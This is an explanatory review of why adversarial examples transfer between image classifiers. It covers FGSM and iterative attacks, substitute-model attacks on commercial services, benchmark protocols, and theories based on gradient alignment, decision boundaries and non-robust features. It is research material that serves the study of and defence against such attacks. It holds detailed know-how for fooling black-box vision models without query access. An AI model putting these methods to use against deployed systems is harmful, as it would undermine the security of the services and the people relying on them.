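# Why adversarial examples transfer between models, and how momentum and spectral dropout strengthen transfer

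## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. It is usually a photograph with a faint pattern added. For example, people still recognise a washing machine in the altered photograph, but the model labels it as something else. An attacker normally computes the pattern from the internals of one model, yet many of the resulting images also mislead other models, including ones with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transferability. It matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a system can build adversarial examples on another model and try them on that system.

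Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples transfer. Some point to similar boundaries between classes in different models, some to fragile patterns in the training data that every model picks up, and some to the way networks store features. Others argue that an attack transfers badly when it fits the model used to create it too closely. Attack designers have raised the rate of transfer by adding momentum to the attack's steps and randomly altering the image's frequencies, among other methods. Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers.

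### Loss, input gradient and budget

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label such as "tabby cat". The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which compute a probability for every label, and f returns the most probable one.

The loss, J(x, y), measures how badly the network does on image x when the true label is y. The standard choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

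The attacker's main tool is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y). It contains one number per pixel value, showing how fast the loss rises or falls as that value increases. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient quickly with backpropagation, which is also used in training.

The change must also stay small. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) defines the attacker's problem as finding the image x′ that maximises J(x′, y) without changing any pixel value by more than ε, and most later work uses this form. The perturbation is x′ − x, and ε is its budget, usually 16 on the scale of 0 to 255 (also written 16/255). Most experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept ε at or below 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

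### FGSM and I-FGSM

The simplest attack solves this problem in one step. Near the original image, the loss behaves roughly like a straight-line function of the pixels, so a perturbation δ raises it by about the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i. Each term is largest when δᵢ uses the whole budget and has the same sign as gᵢ. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

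x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive gradient and −1 for a negative one, so with ε = 16, a pixel value of 120 becomes 136 or 104. The size of the gradient doesn't affect the change, because each pixel has its own limit and there is no reason to change it by less than the full amount.

The same reasoning explains why such small perturbations can change a model's output so much. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. The perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%.

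Neural networks are only roughly linear, and over a large step the approximation breaks down. Kurakin and colleagues therefore split the step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each. They called this the basic iterative method; most papers now call it I-FGSM:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Many experiments set α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. The steps then cannot add up to more than ε, so clipping only affects pixel values near 0 or 255. I-FGSM misleads the model that supplies the gradients far more reliably than FGSM does, but its images often transfer less well. The overfitting explanation starts from this difference.

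### What the attacker knows and wants

Both formulas use gradients, so the attacker must have the weights of the model they are applied to. In a white-box attack, that model is also the target. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the target's internals. A transfer attack is a black-box attack in which the attacker runs FGSM or I-FGSM on a different model, the surrogate, and submits the resulting image to the target.

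Other black-box attacks work by trial and error on the target. The attacker submits many versions of an image, observes the probabilities or just the label that the target returns, and uses them to improve the next version. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) distinguishes transfer attacks as those in which the attacker sends the target no queries while building the adversarial example. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, calls the two kinds "interactive" and "non-interactive". The difference matters in practice because a service can count queries, charge for them or block a suspicious account, and none of these measures hinders an attacker who first contacts the target with the finished image.

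An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label k. A targeted attack lowers the loss for k, which in the formula means replacing y with k and the plus sign with a minus. Targeted transfer is much harder. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large image classifiers, but targeted examples made with the methods then available almost never produced the chosen label on a second model. The second model might still misclassify the image, but with a different wrong label.

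### How transfer came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked mainly with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and used an optimiser to search for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's classification. To test whether such perturbations merely exploited accidents of a single training run, they split the 60,000 training images in half, trained a network on each half, and perturbed the test images until the first network misclassified every one.

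The second network, which was trained on entirely different images, misclassified 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for the first network. The effect was small, but the second network misclassified only 2.1% of unaltered test images and 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same strength. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, its error rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength produced 2.7%. A third network, trained on the same half of the images as the first but with layers of different widths, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples. The much lower error under noise shows that transfer depends on the direction of the perturbation and not only on its strength.

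Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack commercial services. Their attacker could see only the labels that the target returned, not its weights or training data. The attacker asked the target to label 100 to 150 images of digits, then trained a rough surrogate, called a substitute, on those labels. For each image, the attacker computed how the substitute's output varied with each pixel and moved the image slightly in that direction. This produced new images where more labels would most improve the substitute. The target labelled those too, and the cycle repeated, doubling the number of images each time. Finally, the attacker ran FGSM on the substitute to create adversarial examples for the target.

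A neural network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. With substitutes built from 800 queries, a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% and one hosted by Google 88.94%. The substitutes did not have to be good classifiers. The one used against MetaMind labelled only 81.20% of ordinary test digits correctly. Another, which started from digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, labelled 67.00% correctly, yet the misclassification rate for its adversarial examples was still 78.72%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, showed that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines.

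These rates come from favourable conditions. Papernot and colleagues trained the target models themselves by uploading MNIST to each service, so the targets were digit classifiers, not the companies' own products. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, nearly five times the 16/255 now usual for photographs, though digits in near black and white stay legible under it. The method is also a hybrid, because it queries the target to build the substitute and relies on transfer only at the end. Liu and colleagues came closer to a pure transfer attack later that year. They used publicly available models as surrogates and showed that both untargeted and targeted adversarial images transferred to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and labels they did not know.

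### The usual test

Experiments on transfer have since come to follow a common pattern, and a benchmark from February 2026 is a good example. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which most classifiers are trained. The set comes from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences, and each image has a true label and a chosen wrong label for targeted attacks.

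| Element | Choice in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Budget | ε = 16/255 |
| Steps | 10 steps of 1.6/255 (300 steps for targeted attacks) |
| Surrogate | ResNet-50, a convolutional network, unless stated otherwise |
| Undefended targets | VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 (convolutional networks); ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin (transformers) |
| Defences | AT, HGD, RS, NRP and DiffPure |

Convolutional networks combine information from small local patches of an image, while vision transformers relate distant patches directly, so the seven undefended targets range from models similar to the surrogate to quite different designs. Among the defences, adversarial training (AT) trains a model on adversarial examples. Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. HGD, NRP and DiffPure are designed to remove the perturbation from an image before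 classification.

The budget is the most debatable of these choices. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object that a perturbation of 16/255 can damage an image enough to lower the accuracy of many models, even if they share no weakness. Their main test therefore uses an untargeted attack at 4/255. They keep 16/255 for targeted attacks, where general damage is unlikely to produce the label the attacker chose. The objection is reasonable, and it is strongest for studies that lack a comparison with random noise like the one Szegedy and colleagues made.

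### Counting successes

The standard score is the attack success rate. For an untargeted attack, Wang, Ge and colleagues define it as

success rate = (number of adversarial images x′ for which f(x′) ≠ y) ÷ (number of adversarial images)

where f is the target model and y the true label. For a targeted attack the numerator counts the images for which f(x′) = k. The untargeted formula has no term for the label that the target gave to the unaltered image, and so it credits the attack with mistakes that the target was already making.

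Suppose that a target misclassifies 300 of the 1,000 unaltered images, a clean error of 30%. An attack that returns every image unchanged would still have a success rate of 30%, because the target gets the same 300 images wrong. A weak perturbation might correct a few of those errors by chance, but it will usually cause at least as many new ones, so the lowest success rate to expect on this target is about 30%.

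More generally, let c be the clean error and s the share of correctly classified images that the attack overturns. If the images that were wrong at the start stay wrong, then

success rate = c + (1 − c) · s

and therefore s = (success rate − c) ÷ (1 − c). A reported rate of 40% against the target with 30% clean error means that the attack overturned only about 14% of the images it had any chance to overturn. Against a target with 5% clean error, the same 40% means about 37%. For Papernot's attack on the Google model, which had a clean error of 8%, the correction hardly matters: 88.94% becomes about 88%. It matters a great deal when the reported rate is low and the clean error high, a combination that is common among defended models.

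Some studies avoid the problem by testing only on images that all their models classify correctly. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 such images for seven models, and Liu and colleagues used 100 for five. Wang, Zheng and colleagues make the same restriction part of their protocol. The target's clean error is then zero, so a useless attack scores zero. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, rejects the 2017 competition set partly because attackers could get some successes "for free". However, the restriction removes every image that any one of the models misclassifies, so the remaining set depends on which models a study compares. Readers need the target's clean error to compare success rates from studies that restrict their images with rates from studies that don't.

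## The view that models share gradients and decision boundaries

The 2014 paper that introduced FGSM also gave the first detailed explanation of transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the near-linearity FGSM exploits makes a perturbation's direction matter far more than the exact point it reaches. Any perturbation that has a positive dot product with the input gradient raises the loss, and a large enough one changes the label. If two models have similar gradients, many perturbations will therefore fool both. Later researchers expressed this argument as a formula and measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries.

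### Nearly linear models

When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, they found that the network's wrong labels held over a wide, unbroken range. They were arguing against the idea that adversarial examples come from extreme non-linearity and overfitting. In one version of that idea, adversarial examples are scattered through the space of images like rational numbers among the reals, common but confined to very precise locations. If that were so, it would be hard to see why two irregular models would fail at the same locations, let alone give the same wrong label there. The linear account also explains why random noise does so little damage, because the noise's expected dot product with any fixed gradient is zero.

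"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that different models have similar gradients because neural networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier has roughly the same weights whichever part of the training set it learns from, because learning algorithms generalise. To test this on MNIST, the researchers made adversarial examples on a maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, and gave them to two simpler models: a softmax classifier, which is linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near certain learned points. When the maxout network and the simpler model were both wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong labels would agree about 11% of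 the time.

The linear model agreed more often, as the proposal predicts. The RBF network's 54.3% fits the proposal less well, though Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to a strong linear component in that network too. They acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake that models share. In a second experiment, an ensemble of twelve maxout networks with different random seeds misclassified 91.1% of examples aimed at all twelve networks and 87.9% of examples aimed at one. A single network's gradient was therefore almost as useful as the combined one, at least with a perturbation budget of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1.

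*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. Some attack designers have built directly on this explanation. LinBP (linear backpropagation) ignores some of the surrogate's non-linear steps when it computes the gradient. It is among the changes to backpropagation that substantially improved transfer in the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

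### What a borrowed gradient achieves

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much damage a perturbation from one model should do to another. Let g be the target's input gradient at an image and ĝ the surrogate's. If the linear approximation behind FGSM also holds for the target, a perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about the dot product δ · g. The attacker doesn't know g and so maximises δ · ĝ instead. Suppose that the budget ε limits the L2 length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The best choice is then a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖, and the target's loss rises by

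gain = ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker, who can use g itself, gains ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the transfer.

A two-pixel image is enough to show the effect. Let the target's gradient be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let ε be 1. The table also gives the gain from an FGSM-style sign step, which changes each pixel by 1.

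| Gradient the attacker uses | Cosine with (3, 4) | Gain from L2 step | Gain from sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target's own | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.8 | 7 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (4, 3), the L2 step is (0.8, 0.6) and the gain is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. With a surrogate gradient of (4, −3), the gain is zero. The sign step for (4, −3) is (1, −1), which gives 3 − 4 = −1, so the target gets slightly better at classifying the image. The sign step for (4, 3) works as well as the target's own, because both signs match. The cosine between the gradients is therefore an exact measure of transfer only for L2 attacks. FGSM transfer depends on whether the signs agree at the pixels where the target's gradient is large.

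Demontis and colleagues named three factors that affect transfer. The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, limits what any attacker can gain. Gradient alignment, cos θ, determines how much of that gain a particular surrogate achieves. The third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss, does not appear in the formula. It is the variance of the loss at a given point when the surrogate is trained repeatedly on fresh samples of the same kind of data. If this variance is high, the attack may climb to a peak in the loss that exists only in one surrogate. The explanation based on overfitting to the surrogate develops this idea.

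### Tests of the three factors

Demontis and colleagues tested the factors mainly on telling handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones. The models included support vector machines (SVMs), logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a more complex and a simpler version. For most models, the simpler version had stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned function smooth.

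Within each type of model that has gradients, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Gradient size was not a reliable guide to vulnerability across types, since the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. Gradient alignment was useful across types. When two models' gradients aligned better, the perturbations made on them were more similar, and the transferred attack came closer to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Attacks transferred less well from surrogates with more variable losses, so the simpler versions made better surrogates on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate training data. The main findings held in a second test, in which the attacker disguised malicious Android apps by adding up to 30 features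 to each.

The formula does not explain transfer to random forests, which have no input gradient to align with because their trees split the data at fixed thresholds. Perturbations from most of the other models still fooled random forests on digits, even when the perturbations were small. In one tree, Demontis and colleagues found a rule that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A perturbation that changes nearly every pixel will cross many such thresholds. The forests were much harder to fool in the malware test, where the attack changed only a few features. Some transfer therefore comes from weaknesses in the target that the surrogate does not need to share.

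For photographs, the best support comes from smooth surrogates. Adversarial training makes a model's loss smoother, and *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared an adversarially trained surrogate with an ordinary one on ImageNet. With the same attack, examples made on the adversarially trained surrogate fooled four targets of other designs 76.0% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% for examples made on the ordinary one. However, transfer in these tests peaked at a low level of adversarial training, and the paper cites earlier work in which more adversarial training made surrogates smoother but their gradients less similar to the targets'.

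Direct tests of alignment outside standard image classification have given mixed results:

- *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of attacks on radar, tracked the cosine between the surrogate's gradients and those of three targets throughout each attack. The attack with the higher cosine almost all the way, VMI-FGSM, transferred less well than its rival.
- In *FlyHack* (2026), which mainly concerns models of a fly's visual system, perturbations transferred between convolutional networks of the same size in half of the cases, although the average cosine between their gradients was −0.08. The comparison rests on only 24 outcomes.
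- *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant correlation between alignment and damage (0.20, p = 0.70). The study later traced the difference in transfer that alignment was meant to explain to a fault in its surrogate, so this is weak evidence.

The radar result is the hardest of these to reconcile with the theory, because it compares alignment with success along the whole path of an attack. It suggests that alignment helps attacks succeed but is not enough on its own to rank them by success.

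### Shared subspaces

Adversarial examples can still transfer when alignment is low if the perturbation budget is large. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many mutually perpendicular (orthogonal) perturbations fool a model at a single image. FGSM gives only one direction, so they looked for others that still point partly along the gradient.

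Tramèr and colleagues use a geometric limit on how many orthogonal directions can align with the gradient g. For any set of orthogonal directions, the squares of their cosines with g add up to at most 1. If every cosine must be at least α, the set can hold at most 1/α² directions, and a suitable rotation always gives that many if the input has enough dimensions. A required cosine of 0.2, for example, allows 25 directions. If the loss must rise by γ to change the label and the perturbation has length ε, then α = γ/(ε‖g‖). Because γ is unknown, they tried several values and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations.

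On MNIST, with two fully connected networks and perturbations of L2 length 5, they found an average of 44.28 directions per image that fooled the surrogate. Of these, 24.87 also fooled the target, which is why they describe the shared space as about 25-dimensional. Random perturbations of the same length within the space fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. In a set of 44 such directions, each has a cosine of about 0.15 with the surrogate's gradient, an angle of more than 80 degrees. A length of 5 is large, though, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1.

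The shared space was much smaller for convolutional networks. Tramèr and colleagues found 15.18 directions on the surrogate on average, and only 2.24 of them transferred, although random perturbations in the space still fooled the target 63% of the time. The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions therefore applies to simple networks on simple images. Based on the idea of shared subspaces, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that companies test a model with some surrogates that resemble it internally and some that do not, to cover as many different subspaces as possible.

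### How close the boundaries are

A perturbation that crosses one model's decision boundary will also cross another's if the second boundary is only slightly further in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues measured this gap between pairs of models, using a logistic classifier, an SVM and a neural network. From each test image, they moved in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, or a random point that one of the models placed in another class. They recorded how far they had moved when each model first changed its label, and took the difference between the two distances.

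For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary in all three kinds of direction. On MNIST, for instance, the logistic classifier's boundary was about 4 units away in the direction of the nearest image of another class, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. But the gaps in adversarial directions were much larger when the SVM was the surrogate, probably because of how it handled more than two classes.

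Adversarial training moved the decision boundary surprisingly little. In the adversarial direction, an ordinary neural network's boundary was 1.64 units from the image on average. The distance from that boundary to another ordinary network's was 0.32 units, and the distance to an adversarially trained network's was 0.63 units. A perturbation of about 2.3 units would therefore cross both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network's boundaries on average. The attack used 5 units, more than twice that amount.

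Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, applied the same measure to three sets of slightly harder images, including CIFAR-10. The smaller the gap between two models, the more often the target gave the same wrong label as the surrogate, with correlations stronger than −0.90. Part of this correlation is built in, because the measure follows the surrogate's own adversarial direction and so comes close to measuring transfer itself. On one image set, however, even networks with the same design and initial weights gave different wrong labels for about 20% of the adversarial examples from a one-step targeted attack. Similar boundaries around the true class can explain why both models fail, but not which wrong label each one gives.

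Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, further object that Papernot and colleagues' adversarial examples transferred even though their substitutes misclassified many ordinary digits. The substitutes' boundaries therefore cannot have matched the targets' closely. A defender of the boundary account can reasonably reply that the boundaries need to agree only near the attacked images and in the attacked direction, but must then give up the claim that the models are similar overall.

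### Where transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues also asked whether transfer is inevitable between accurate models that are each vulnerable to attack. They began with a perturbation that needs no surrogate. To fool models that distinguish 3s from 7s, they shifted each digit by an L2 distance of 4 in the direction from the average image of its own class to the average image of the other.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
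|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They proved that such a shift fools a model with non-zero probability under two conditions. The weights of the model's last layer must align closely enough with the line between the class averages in the model's internal representation. The earlier layers must also turn a shift between the averages in pixel space into roughly the corresponding shift in that representation. The first condition held for all four models, and the second held for all but the convolutional network, which was also the hardest to fool.

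Tramèr and colleagues then modified the data set so that adversarial examples no longer transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. They allowed pixel values to be negative and marked two central pixels, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can tell the classes apart by multiplying the two values, but no weighted sum of them separates the classes, so a linear model learns to ignore the mark. On the original digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the two models. On the marked digits, both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbations that worked on one had no effect on the other. The mark is artificial, but the result shows that two models can solve the same task accurately, and both be easy to fool, without sharing a weakness.

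### Proofs for simple models

Some simple models must share adversarial directions. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) defines v as an adversarial direction for a model at a correctly classified point x if the model assigns a different label to x + cv for some c > 0. The definition sets no limit on c, so the perturbation cv need not be small.

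Consider linear classifiers, which label a point x by the sign of w · x + b, and a training set in which each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Among the classifiers that label every training point correctly, one leaves the widest gap between the classes. Its weights w* are a sum of terms aᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no aᵢ is negative and the products aᵢyᵢ add up to zero. For any other classifier (w, b) that labels the whole set correctly, it follows that

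w · w* = Σ aᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) > 0

The b terms cancel, and the remaining sum is positive because yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is positive for every correctly classified point. Every such classifier is therefore at least partly aligned with w*. Moving a point with label +1 along −w* lowers its score under all of them, and moving it far enough changes all of their predictions.

A second theorem covers two classifiers that learn from separate samples of n points each and make some errors. It assumes that the inputs have length at most R and the weights length at most B, that the two training runs are independent, and that each classifier is correct by a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ρ of its data. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least (1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n) points of each sample. For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the guarantee covers about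 4,790 points of each sample when BR = 10, and none once BR exceeds about 34.

The result for neural networks is narrower. It applies only to networks with two labels, one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), and no negative output weights. In such a network, the region with label −1 is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Take one training point from each class and let v be the step from the −1 point to the +1 point. If the −1 region contained an endless line in direction v from any of its points, it would also have to contain the parallel line from the chosen −1 point, because the region is convex. But that line runs through the +1 point, so moving in direction v must eventually lead out of the region from any point inside it. This holds for every network of this type that classifies the training set correctly, but only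 for points with label −1.

The direction v also works on linear classifiers, whereas w* can fail on these networks. To test whether real attacks show the same asymmetry, Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and 50 SVMs, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. Adversarial examples transferred well within each group. Examples from the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than random noise did, but examples from the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. This counts against Goodfellow's proposal that networks resemble the linear classifier for the same data, which would imply that examples made on a linear model transfer well to a network. It also qualifies the advice to use simple surrogates. Demontis and colleagues compared simpler and more complex versions of the same type of model, so their finding does not mean that a linear surrogate is a good choice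 against a neural network.

### A theory based on the shape of the data

Chen and Liu's theory replaces similar boundaries with a similar sense of where real data lie. They assume that natural images occupy a smooth surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and that different classes on it are at least 2λ apart. The perturbation budget ε is at most λ. Each model is a product of two functions. The first compares the distances from x to the regions that the model has learned for the two classes, and its sign gives the label. The second is a multiplier that depends on d, the distance from x to the manifold:

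φ(x) = (r − d)/(r + d)

The multiplier is 1 on the manifold, falls as x moves away, and becomes negative when d exceeds r, which reverses the label. For example, with r = 4, a perturbation that moves an image 5 units off the manifold gives φ = −1/9.

Suppose that both models have the same multiplier φ, that r is smaller than ε, and that the image lies in a region the surrogate has learned to label. The classes are too far apart for a perturbation within the budget to change the sign of the first function in either model. The label can then change only when φ becomes negative, which happens in both models at once. Every adversarial example for the surrogate therefore transfers, even if the surrogate labelled the original image wrongly. Chen and Liu use this result to explain why Papernot's inaccurate substitutes succeeded. They also prove that an adversarial example exists at every natural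 image if r is below a limit set by the curvature of the manifold. This guarantee does not hold where the manifold bends sharply, which they offer as a reason why transfer attacks are hard to improve.

The theory depends heavily on the shared multiplier. Chen and Liu prove that, with another choice of multiplier, the surrogate's adversarial examples for many images do not transfer. They also assume that the target classifies all natural data correctly. ReLU networks can approximate the models in the theory, but the main result is weaker for them. The perturbation is guaranteed to reduce the target's confidence but not to change its predicted label.

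### Why should the gradients align?

Each version of this view assumes some similarity between the models and derives transfer from it. Demontis and colleagues measure alignment but do not explain where it comes from, and Chen and Liu assume that both models learn the same shape. Recent attack design also relies on such an assumption. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves an advantage for its targeted attack, assuming a condition on how the surrogate's gradients relate to the target's. Charles and colleagues come closest to deriving the similarity, but only for simple models and with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They also do not show that an attack on one model will find the shared direction rather than one that fools only that model.

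Goodfellow's answer was that models learn similar weights because they generalise. But two models can classify the same images almost perfectly while relying on different pixels, as in the example of the marked digits, so accuracy alone does not guarantee similar weights. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found transfer even between networks that had no training images in common. One possible reason separately trained networks have similar gradients is that their data contain predictive but fragile patterns, called non-robust features, that many models learn.

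## The view that models learn the same fragile features from data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks transfer because separately trained models learn the same non-robust features. In support, they trained classifiers on adversarial examples whose labels looked wrong to people, and the classifiers learned to recognise ordinary photographs.

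Ilyas and colleagues start from the premise that standard training rewards only accuracy. A person may identify a cat by its ears and tail, but nothing in that training favors these over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. They argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help the model classify new images correctly, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated such examples as accidents of overfitting or of the large number of pixels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, describe this theory as widely accepted but add that some adversarial examples do not use such patterns.

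### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry its subject is. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. With E for the average over images and their labels, the definitions are:

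- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ. Its sign then tends to match the label.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum is over all the perturbations δ that the budget allows.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

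Suppose each image consists of only two numbers, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.2 in L2 distance.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Average for label +1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average for label −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness, E[y · f(x)] | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst perturbation | 0.57 | −0.89 |

The second number predicts the label better because it varies so little within each class. But its class averages are only 0.2 apart, so the attacker can shift it from one average to the other. The first number is less useful for predicting the label, but it is robust.

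Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general case, in which each class follows a normal distribution. The classes have averages μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary within a class. The best-fitting classifier labels x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the two numbers in the example vary independently, each one's weight is its average divided by its variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. A typical image with label +1, (1, 0.1), has a score of 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the second number by 0.2 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier labels the image −1.

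These weights depend only on the data. Two classifiers that estimate μ and Σ from separate large samples will both learn weights close to (1, 40), so their gradients will align and the same perturbation will fool both. This explains why gradients align, which Demontis and colleagues left open, but only for one simple type of classifier. Experiments are needed to determine whether different deep networks learn the same non-robust features from photographs.

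### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on a set of photographs.
2. Choose a new class t for each training image, and perturb the image until the network assigns it to t.
3. Relabel the perturbed image as t. A dog perturbed towards "cat" now has the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these pairs alone, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

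Ilyas and colleagues used two data sets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broader ones, such as "dog" and "bird". They made the perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack similar to I-FGSM, using 100 steps and limiting the L2 norm to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. In either data set, a perturbation of the maximum size, spread evenly over the image, would change each pixel value by about 2 on a 0 to 255 scale.

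In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always changed each class to the next one on the list, and the last class to the first.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

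Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, always predicting "dog" would be right about 58% of the time, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes the dataset combines are dogs. But the relabelling gives most or all of the dog images other labels, so training on these pairs does not favour "dog" as a default prediction.

The accuracies support the feature view because the perturbations were almost the only link between the images and their new labels. The new classifier could do well on ordinary photographs only if the perturbation towards "cat" contained something that real pictures of cats also contain. If the perturbations had only exploited flaws in the first network, the new classifier would have learned to detect those flaws, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs would have stayed near chance.

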